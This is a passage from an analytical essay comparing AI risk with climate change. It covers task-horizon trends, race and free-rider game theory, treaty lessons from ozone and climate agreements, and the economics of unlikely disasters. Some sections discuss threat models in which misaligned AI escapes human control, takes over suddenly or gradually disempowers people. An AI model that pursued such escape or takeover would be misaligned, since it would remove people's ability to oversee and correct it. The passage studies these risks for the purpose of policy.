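If the trend holds, the length of these tasks would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year delay. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but because growth compounds, a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put two-year growth anywhere from about 70-fold to 170-fold. At METR's older long-run estimate of one doubling every six to seven months, the horizon would grow only 11-fold to 16-fold over the same period.

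It is also unclear what a hundredfold rise would mean in practice. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a January note on common misreadings of its work, METR (2026) says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate. METR also puts little trust in horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length require working with other people.

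The strongest challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a different index into task lengths. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to apply "a hundredfold" only to well-defined test tasks, not to office work.

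Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it should be compared with the growth of carbon dioxide in the air, not with 0.04°C of warming, because it measures a driver of harm rather than the harm itself. Carbon dioxide grows by about 2.2 parts per million a year, or about 1% in two years, and researchers know a good deal about how it leads to damage through heat, drought and rising seas. A longer task horizon lets AI do more useful work, and it does harm only if somebody misuses the ability, the developers lose control or institutions hand over too much. The extra 1% of carbon dioxide will certainly do some harm, while the hundredfold rise in task horizon might do none or far more.

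The example does support a narrower point about making rules. The climate will hardly change while officials spend two years negotiating a climate agreement, but an AI agreement that takes two years to negotiate may end up describing systems nobody uses any more.

### Tipping points and lock-in

Delay can make a problem larger, and it could also carry the world past a point from which it cannot easily return. A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change feeds on itself. The Amazon forest, for example, makes much of its own rain, because trees release water that falls again further inland. If people clear enough of the forest, the remaining trees get less rain and more of them die, so the forest may keep turning into grassland after the clearing has stopped.

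Ojanen concludes that in extreme scenarios, both problems could lead to irreversible lock-in. The climate could cross tipping points, and advanced AI systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Ojanen recommends precaution in both cases. Climate economists have argued at length over how much precaution an unlikely disaster justifies.

Climate change and AI could both pass a point of no return before most of the harm occurs, but the harm could follow much sooner with AI. An ice sheet can pass that point long before most of it has melted. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* warns that even after emissions reach net zero, ice caps will keep melting and seas will keep rising, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. People cannot undo this, but they have time to move cities. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the harm might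 follow within days or months, and people could hardly adapt.

The evidence differs too. Geologists can study ice sheets that collapsed in the distant past, but nobody has seen an AI lock-in, so claims about whether a threshold exists, and where it lies, are based only on argument.

### When the harm from AI itself builds slowly

The comparison with climate change has looked weakest where AI harm is sudden, but some researchers think a slow catastrophe is more likely. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, the familiar picture of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk. In the second, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

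Kasirzadeh explicitly compares AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. To show how this might happen with AI, she imagines the year 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations add to the strain. These harms make one another worse. For example, governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. She borrows the mechanism from research on networks such as power grids, where the failure of one station can overload others until the whole grid goes down.

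The analogy is weakest in its claim that AI harms accumulate. Carbon dioxide emissions add up because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. But harms such as a faked video and a lost job have no common unit, and societies recover from many of them. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries during an overall decline, and she leaves it to others to set thresholds. Her account describes one way AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't provide a way to tell how far along the world is.

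Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, have a better answer to the question of what accumulates. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well in large part because they needed people to function. Workers receive around 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to care what people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to look after people. As dependence on machines accumulates, people lose bargaining power.

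This could happen without any AI rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes machines more necessary. Companies that profit from automation spend some of that money on influencing politics, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the early stages could look like prosperity. People might grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, and in the worst case they would eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food.

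As with emissions, each step benefits whoever takes it, and the harm falls on everyone later. The advantage of having few culprits also largely disappears. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and lacking any single defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to come downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A regulator who watched only the leading developers would miss most of the process, much as a climate regulator would by watching only oil wells and not cars. The conflict between generations also returns, since people who enjoy cheap AI services now would leave their children less able to change course.

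Jedlička objects that these accounts leave out society's reaction. In both, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, and people move towards disaster without serious resistance. He thinks this is implausible because people have always argued over new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their direction. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist.

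The climate record supports both sides. People noticed, protested and passed laws, and growth in total emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year in the last one. That is the kind of reaction Jedlička has in mind. But it has been too weak to stop the increase. After more than three decades of climate treaties, total emissions are still set to rise in 2026, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

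On Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI would also weaken people's means of opposing it, such as votes and strikes. Warming does not do this, so people can still push for emissions cuts in 2050 in much the same ways as today. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the resistance that Jedlička expects would have to come early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers.

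## Is AI as hard to agree on internationally as climate change?

Hassabis has cited weak cooperation on climate change as a bad sign for international rules on AI. That inference works only if governments have similar reasons for not cooperating in both cases, and for the most part they don't. Governments that won't cut emissions usually hope that others will do it, while those that won't slow AI development are more often afraid that a rival will develop advanced AI first. Economists model the two situations differently, and the remedies also differ.

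### Free riding on other countries' cuts

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Suppose there are ten countries, and each unit of emission cuts costs the country that makes it 1 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 0.3. A country that cuts one unit alone loses 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If all ten cut one unit, each gets 10 × 0.3 = 3 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. But a country that stops cutting while the other nine continue gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 at no cost. Each country is therefore 0.7 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. If all ten governments reason this way, none of them cuts, and each gains 0 instead of 2.

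Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all cooperated. The ten governments could agree completely about the science and still fail to cooperate. Even if new research raised the estimated benefit of a cut from 0.3 to 0.5, each country would still lose by acting alone.

Free riding happens in AI as well as in climate policy. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay to improve its own. Safety research is perhaps the clearest case, since anyone can use a published method. But a developer that goes ahead while others hold back may win the race as well as save money.

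### A race between two developers

A race is a contest in which each side takes more risk for fear that a rival will finish first. Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize of 10, and if both go ahead, each has an equal chance of winning. If either goes ahead, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each developer loses 100. If neither does, both get 0.

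A developer that proceeds alone can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, which equals 10 − 110p. If both proceed, each can expect 5 − 105p. A developer that holds back while its rival proceeds gets no prize but still bears the risk, so it can expect −100p.

| Chance of disaster | Proceeding alone | Both proceeding | Holding back while the rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 1.85 | −3 |
| 7% | 2.3 | −2.35 | −7 |
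| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 |

If the rival is going ahead anyway, a developer always does better by joining in, because the danger is already there and holding back only gives up a chance at the prize. If the rival holds back, going ahead is worthwhile only if p, the probability of disaster, is below 10/110, or about 9%. Both developers would rather hold back together than race if p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

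Between 4.8% and 9%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the climate example. Below 4.8%, the developers face no dilemma because both prefer racing, though the rest of the world might not. Above 9%, neither developer wants to proceed alone, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other. The race is also stable, since a developer that expects its rival to proceed will proceed too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper, notes that it is the easier problem, because any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

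The more likely disaster is, the less a developer needs to trust its rival before holding back. With these payoffs, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. At 20% it needs to be only 25% sure, and at 50% about 5% sure.

Shared beliefs about danger therefore matter more in AI policy than in climate policy. Convincing both developers that the risk is 20% rather than 7% changes the kind of game they are playing. Convincing only one is not enough, because a developer that believes the risk is 3% will proceed whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes it is 20% will also proceed if it knows this. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. These fall on opposite sides of the 9% threshold only by coincidence, since the threshold comes from invented payoffs,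 but disagreement this wide could easily decide whether an agreement holds.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. The usual argument for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever ran it could dominate their own country. They conclude that a government that accepts the usual argument should fear these dangers too.

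The argument leaves out how bad losing would be. The worse a government thinks a rival's victory would be, the surer it must be of the rival's restraint before it agrees to stop racing. In the example above, the loser gets nothing, and at a 20% risk of disaster a government needs to be 25% sure. If it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster, it needs to be 79% sure. Katzke and Futerman make that assumption in one of their own examples, where they count Chinese military dominance and loss of control as equally bad for the United States.

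The example is simplistic in other ways. A company that counts only its own losses might put the loss from a disaster at 10 instead of 100, which would make proceeding alone worthwhile at any risk below 50%. The presence of a second developer might also lead both to cut corners. If that raised the chance of disaster from 10% to more than about 14%, holding back would be better even when the rival went ahead. Real developers also make repeated decisions instead of deciding once and waiting for the result.

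### Cutting corners, and watching each other do it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety AI developers might give up when none of them can stay out of the race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

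Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that gives up a sliver of safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is extra risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the price balance:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In this model, when two teams have full enmity and μ = 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have only half the enmity, they take full precautions and the disaster never happens. Having few developers and decent relations between them greatly reduces the risk in the model, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

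Sharing information can make a race more dangerous, which complicates the case for inspections. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts more corners. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite, that hiding progress makes restraint harder. In the older model each team chooses once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any time. A firm that sees its rival accelerate can therefore respond, but a rival that hides its progress can build a lead first. This suggests that openness helps when developers are already showing some restraint, but that learning the race is close may make things worse when they are not.

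Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper after Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In their model of two competing firms, risk grows with the distance between the most advanced system and the state of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels they may either race or pace themselves, and when it is high they always pace themselves, even though they care only about profit and no government intervenes. A leading firm that pauses lowers the danger at once, whereas a single country can hardly do that by cutting emissions. However, the result requires both firms to know how large the risk is, and developers disagree about that.

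People in a laboratory were less responsive to risk than either model would predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step in a race, and an unsafe one, worth a step and a half. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, and players who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to take risks. The researchers found these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses failed, and the setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a shared disaster. Still, it's a reason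 to think that seeing a rival hold back may encourage restraint more than another warning would.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Free riding is not inevitable even in climate policy. If countries knew that emissions above a certain level would cause a disaster, each would have a selfish reason to help stay below it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of disaster would then enforce an agreement to limit emissions.

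In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding how many chips to buy, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

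With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. The experimenters then used a spinning wheel to pick a threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had chosen. Every group failed, whether the size of the loss was certain or not. With an uncertain threshold and a fixed loss, groups proposed 166 chips on average, compared with 152 when the threshold was fixed, but bought only 77, compared with 151.

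The collapse happens because a wide range of possible thresholds makes each chip worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The buyer therefore gets €0.20 for €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. If the range is only 10 chips, the same purchase lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer. The selfish reason to buy should disappear once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

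Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked this prediction with 500 more students.

| Where the threshold could lie | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if the group is one short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
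| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The drop comes between the second and third rows, as the theory predicts. Students buying poker chips are very different from governments rebuilding their power stations, but in climate diplomacy, as in the experiment, pledges often fall short of the agreed goal and actions often fall short of the pledges.

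AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Experts disagree about whether an AI disaster would kill everyone or do less harm, and the experiments suggest that this kind of doubt need not prevent cooperation. But nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous either, whereas the students at least knew that a threshold existed. A developer that decides not to train a somewhat larger model gives up something definite for a small and unknown reduction in the chance of crossing a threshold that nobody can locate. That makes the choice more like a prisoner's dilemma again, even if both sides agree that the total danger is well above 9%.

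Better warnings might help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round version of the game with 240 people, in which some groups received a narrower range for the threshold halfway through. A warning that placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value raised contributions significantly. It also lifted the average chance of avoiding disaster from 42% to 61%, though this difference could be due to chance because there were only ten groups on each side. A warning accurate to within 30% had no measurable effect. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are supposed to provide such warnings, but without an agreed measure of danger, no test today can locate a threshold to within 10%.

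### What the ozone treaty had

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should write penalties into the treaty rather than keep relying on fear of crossing a threshold. The example they want negotiators to follow is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). Those eleven years are about as long as OpenAI has existed. For the Paris Agreement, negotiators settled for pledges and reviews with few legal duties so that an American president could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues use the agreement to illustrate a general trade-off, in which a treaty can have many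 members or strict rules but seldom both. The concession did not keep the United States in the agreement, which it has left twice.

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers of ozone-depleting substances, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes. The treaty now has 198 parties and covers around 100 substances. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes this to binding schedules that set different timetables for rich and poor countries, trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and a Multilateral Fund that paid for poorer countries to switch to alternatives.

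The ten-country example shows how the sanctions worked. A country that stays out of an agreement among the other nine saves 0.7. If each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.1, the country loses 0.9 by staying out, so joining is in its own interest. With only five members, it would lose 0.5 and still stay out. Trade measures can therefore prevent free riding if enough countries join at the start, and there were few enough CFC producers to make that possible.

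| What helped with ozone | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A few countries made nearly all the CFCs | Yes for the most capable systems, no for their use |
| Substitutes were available or on the way | No proven way to get the same abilities safely |
| Members could restrict trade with outsiders | Possibly, through advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| A fund paid poorer countries to switch | No, though members could share access to safe systems |
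| Some producers stood to gain from the rules | Perhaps, but critics see that as a reason for suspicion |

The biggest problem with AI is the lack of a substitute. CFCs could be replaced because another gas could keep food cold. But in AI, the ability that makes a system valuable is often the one that makes it dangerous. Specialised systems for drug discovery or weather forecasting could do some of what a general system does, but a government that thinks the general system would decide a war won't give it up for them.

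Commercial interest is also less helpful for AI than it was for cooling chemicals. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, a paper on cooling chemicals, reports that some major American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in speeding up the change. Large AI developers might profit from strict rules too, if smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn of this. But DuPont and its peers could sell the replacement chemicals, while a company that agrees not to build a more powerful AI model can sell only its existing one.

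The Montreal Protocol, though successful, had a harmful side effect. It encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A treaty that limits the largest AI training runs could likewise push developers towards methods that are harder to detect.

### Checking an agreement, and ending it

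An AI agreement would also need a way to check that members comply. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, doubt that inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency could be adapted, partly because AI doesn't leave the kind of traces that nuclear inspectors rely on. They add that AI has many civilian uses and is hard to contain, especially once developers have released it openly.

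Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they want to control much less. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since military and civilian uses are so mixed that thorough inspections would expose secrets. But a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could supply more evidence. They add that in a trust dilemma the checks needn't be perfect. This follows from the percentages above, since the more danger both sides see, the less certain each needs to be that the other is complying.

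These views are mostly compatible. Satellites can find a data center but not a copied model, and Katzke and Futerman concede that their plan would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would go on improving AI below the cap. Even with perfect checks, then, a country that respects the cap may still be getting closer to the danger, whereas a country that makes no CFCs has stopped adding them to the problem.

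Finke mainly asks how an agreement to limit AI would end, which climate negotiators have hardly had to consider. Nobody plans to bring back CFCs or to return to coal after a successful climate treaty, but most people who want to limit AI want to lift the limits once it is safe. Finke looked at past agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

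Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, whereas leaving the Paris Agreement takes a year. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A short notice period makes joining easier, but it also means each member can count on the others' restraint for only four months ahead.

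### Summits without a treaty behind them

Governments now hold AI summits that resemble the yearly climate conferences. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda widened from catastrophic risks to include investment and access, and the name changed from the AI Safety Summit at the first meeting to the AI Impact Summit at the fourth. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. None of the four summits produced binding limits on the development of advanced AI.

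Climate diplomacy is often disappointing, but it has a structure that AI diplomacy still lacks, so AI summits are less like climate conferences than they appear. Climate conferences take place under a treaty, the 1992 framework convention, which gives them a permanent secretariat and requires members to report their emissions. Each host of an AI summit largely sets its own agenda, and a country that ignores the summit's declaration breaks no law.

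The meetings might still build trust, which matters more in a trust dilemma than in a free-rider problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, concludes that the best outcomes come from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and eventually agreeing on treaties with rigorous verification. The summits have made a start on the first two. The tools for verifying a treaty still largely need to be developed; according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government in September 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

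The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law was the first binding AI treaty, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It doesn't limit how powerful AI may become, and it leaves out national defence. It is a framework convention, which states broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The climate and ozone treaties began the same way, but binding limits took effect within four years of the 1985 ozone convention and thirteen years after the 1992 climate convention. The ozone negotiators had only a few producers to deal with, and a substitute was being developed. AI negotiators would also have few producers to deal with, but no substitute.

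## Does the climate case for insuring against unlikely disasters apply to AI?

Even without a treaty, each government has to decide how much to give up now to avoid an unlikely disaster. In the best-known answer for climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that policy should depend less on the most likely amount of warming than on the small chance of an extreme amount, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Some writers on AI have borrowed his argument.

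### How a small chance can outweigh the likely case

The argument starts with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC put it at about 3°C, probably between 2°C and 4.5°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains why. Scientists can learn much about the middle of the range from past observations, but they have never observed a planet warming this fast, so their estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions. Because they don't know which estimate is right, they have to give some weight to the alarming ones, which raises the overall probability of extreme values.

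How likely the extremes are depends on the shape of the probability distribution. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes stay likely enough that they can dominate the decision. Weitzman compared a fat-tailed curve, the Pareto distribution, with the thin-tailed bell curve. He set both so that sensitivity has a 50% chance of being at least 3°C and a 15% chance of being at least 4.5°C. On the fat-tailed curve, the chance that it is at least s degrees is

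0.5 × (3/s)^2.97, which for 10°C gives 0.5 × 0.3^2.97 ≈ 1.4%

On the bell curve, the same two conditions imply a standard deviation of about 1.45°C. A value of 10°C is then 4.8 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance of a value that high or higher is about 0.00007%.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
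| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

The figures are Weitzman's, except for the thin-tailed probability of 8°C, because his table seems to contain a misprint there. The curves give similar probabilities for the likely cases, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

The calculation also depends on how much damage warming does. Standard economic models assumed that damage grows roughly with the square of the warming, so 10°C would cost the world only 19% of its output. If the economy first grew by 2% a year for two centuries, output would still be 44 times today's instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this unconvincing. He cited research finding that with 11°C to 12°C of warming, the places where more than half of today's population lives would, at least once a year, become hot and humid enough to kill a person in about six hours.

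How much extreme warming adds to the expected loss depends on whether damage grows faster than probability shrinks. On the fat-tailed curve, doubling the warming makes it about eight times less likely. If the damage quadruples, the more extreme range adds half as much to the expected loss as the milder one. If the damage grows sixteenfold, it adds twice as much, and the next doubling adds twice as much again. On the thin-tailed curve, probabilities fall so quickly that the extremes add little to the expected loss under either assumption.

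Weitzman therefore favored stronger climate policy even though disaster was unlikely. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely. On his fat-tailed curve, the chance of eventually warming by 10°C or more is 4.8% if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but 0.83% at 500. Waiting for proof is a poor alternative, because about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after emissions stopped. "Insurance" is a slightly misleading word for emissions cuts, since they reduce the risk of a disaster for which nobody could compensate the world.

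### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) had already given the idea an extreme mathematical form, which he called the "dismal theorem". If the tail is fat enough and people dread ruin strongly enough, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so economists cannot use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to pay to avoid it.

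Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduces the theorem to two numbers. Let c be people's consumption after the catastrophe, as a share of its normal level. Near zero, the probability density of c behaves like c^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. The harm of having to live on c behaves like c^(1−α), where α is above 1 and measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss adds up probability times harm all the way down to zero:

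expected loss ∝ ∫₀¹ c^k × c^(1−α) dc, which is infinite if α ≥ k + 2

If k = 1 and α = 2, the product is 1 at every level of consumption and the total stays finite. If α is 3.5 with the same k, the product is c^−1.5. Adding it up from 1% of normal consumption to 100% gives 18. Starting from 0.01% gives 198, and starting from 0.0001% gives 1,998. Each time the analyst extends the range to consumption a hundred times lower, the total grows about tenfold, and this continues without limit.

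William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, thinks these conditions are too special to overturn ordinary analysis. The harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that weighed harm this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, but real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is very expensive. The probability of extreme outcomes also has to fall very slowly as they get worse. Nordhaus argues from ice-core records that climate sensitivity is probably no higher than about 12°C, and a firm ceiling would keep the expected loss finite. He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found too few extreme ones for the theorem to hold, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

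Weitzman called the infinity "a side show". He replied that an economist can remove it by capping the harm, but the answer then depends on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Nordhaus distinguishes tails that dominate every calculation from tails that only change the answer a lot, and the second kind is enough to justify stronger policy. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that half or more of the expected loss from climate change comes from the tail. Quiggin adds that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, have a probability below 5%, which the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely".

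Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that justify attention to unlikely extremes. Weitzman thought climate change was the more critical danger, though he conceded that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for ranking it above genetically modified crops and asteroids, but not above the other dangers, including runaway computers.

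### Climate change "on steroids"

In 2026 an energy researcher applied the argument for insuring against unlikely disasters to AI in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future. The article cites Weitzman's view that even an unlikely collapse of civilization justifies an aggressive climate policy, and calls AI "climate change on steroids". It describes both dangers as global, possibly existential and perhaps irreversible, but adds that some experts expect an AI catastrophe within several years rather than decades or centuries. The researcher doesn't know how likely such a catastrophe is, but concludes that policymakers should start building guardrails immediately even if the chance is small.

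This conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on most of Weitzman's mathematics. He needed a fat tail because warming can be more or less severe and its damage has no obvious limit, whereas human extinction is a single outcome with nothing more extreme beyond it. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, also isn't far out in a tail. It is close to the 6% probability that Weitzman's fat-tailed curve gives for a climate sensitivity of 6°C or more. Anyone who accepts such a figure can multiply it by the harm without using the dismal theorem. The theorem also gives those who reject the figure no reason to accept it, because it deals with how to weigh uncertain probabilities and provides no evidence about AI.

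Legal scholars have also looked to climate policy for guidance on AI. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers should anticipate society-wide harm from AI as they already do in climate science, public health and finance. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, draw lessons from climate policy for AI that could match people across most tasks. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) had already offered a better reason for precaution than a fat tail. He says the best case for acting early against rare catastrophes is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. By this test, the case for precaution is much stronger for extinction, which allows no second attempt, than for faulty medical software, which a regulator can correct after the first failures.

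### Charles Jones puts a price on it

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford has worked out what a government might spend. His starting point, in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, is the value that American agencies put on preventing one death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person would therefore pay

1% × $10 million = $100,000

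This is more than annual output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. Spending this much can make sense because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty. If the danger arrives once in the next ten to twenty years, the sum comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

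The sum gives the value of removing the risk entirely, which no government can achieve by spending. Jones's full model therefore also includes how much of the risk spending can remove. In the main case, the chance of extinction within ten years is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending equal to one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

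| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

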